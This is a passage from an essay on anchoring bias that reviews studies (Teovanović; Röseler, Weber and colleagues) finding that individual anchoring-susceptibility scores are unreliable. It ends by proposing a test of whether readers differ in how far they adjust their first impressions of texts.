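Teovanović also tested whether intelligence helps people to adjust. Overall it made no difference. But among the 37 students who got at least one answer right on a reflection test, which measures whether people resist the first response that comes to mind, those with higher scores on a reasoning test moved less toward the anchor (a correlation of −0.51). Among the other 199, the correlation was 0.11 and not significant. Teovanović had predicted this pattern, reasoning that ability only helps people who are inclined to use it. The evidence is still weak, because the reflection test had just three questions and a reliability of 0.40, and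 37 people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

A more basic problem is that the score may not measure adjustment from the anchor at all. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* that people who have already answered a question have two anchors, their own answer and the new number. Someone who moves toward the new number may be susceptible to anchoring or may just be willing to take advice. The only personality trait that predicted Teovanović's scores was openness, which fits the advice-taking interpretation. The same objection applies to *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021), which used a 12-question version of the method.

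Röseler and colleagues therefore left such studies out when they combined data from 41 others, with 9,825 participants. The average correlation between questions was about 0.13. In the few studies with higher correlations, the scores mostly reflected whether a person tended to give high or low numbers. Someone who always guesses high will seem to stay close to high anchors and move far from low ones.

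A shortage of questions does not seem to fully explain why individuals' anchoring scores are unreliable. By the formula above, 17 questions with a correlation of 0.13 should give a reliability of about 0.7. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Weber and Röseler (2025) gave 78 people 17 usable questions, on subjects ranging from the weight of polar bears to the price of new cars, after explaining anchoring and asking them to resist it. The anchors still influenced estimates on 14 of the questions, but none of the four ways of scoring individuals had a reliability above 0.15.

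These results make it hard to claim that some people are generally poor adjusters, though they don't prove that everyone adjusts equally. They are also roughly what we would expect from the stopping rule. If people stop at the edge of their plausible range, how far they adjust depends on what they know about the subject. A person may have a narrow range for the average height of women and a wide one for the distance between Russia and the United States, so her score on one question would be a poor guide to her score on the other.

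The evidence that readers differ in their anchors is better, because the students in Hong Kong rated the same scene differently after reading different backgrounds. Whether some readers also stay closer to their first impressions across many texts is still unknown, because the reliability studies used numbers rather than texts. Researchers could test this by giving each reader a few dozen ambiguous messages with randomly chosen backgrounds and asking for a first impression, a range of plausible readings and a final reading of each.
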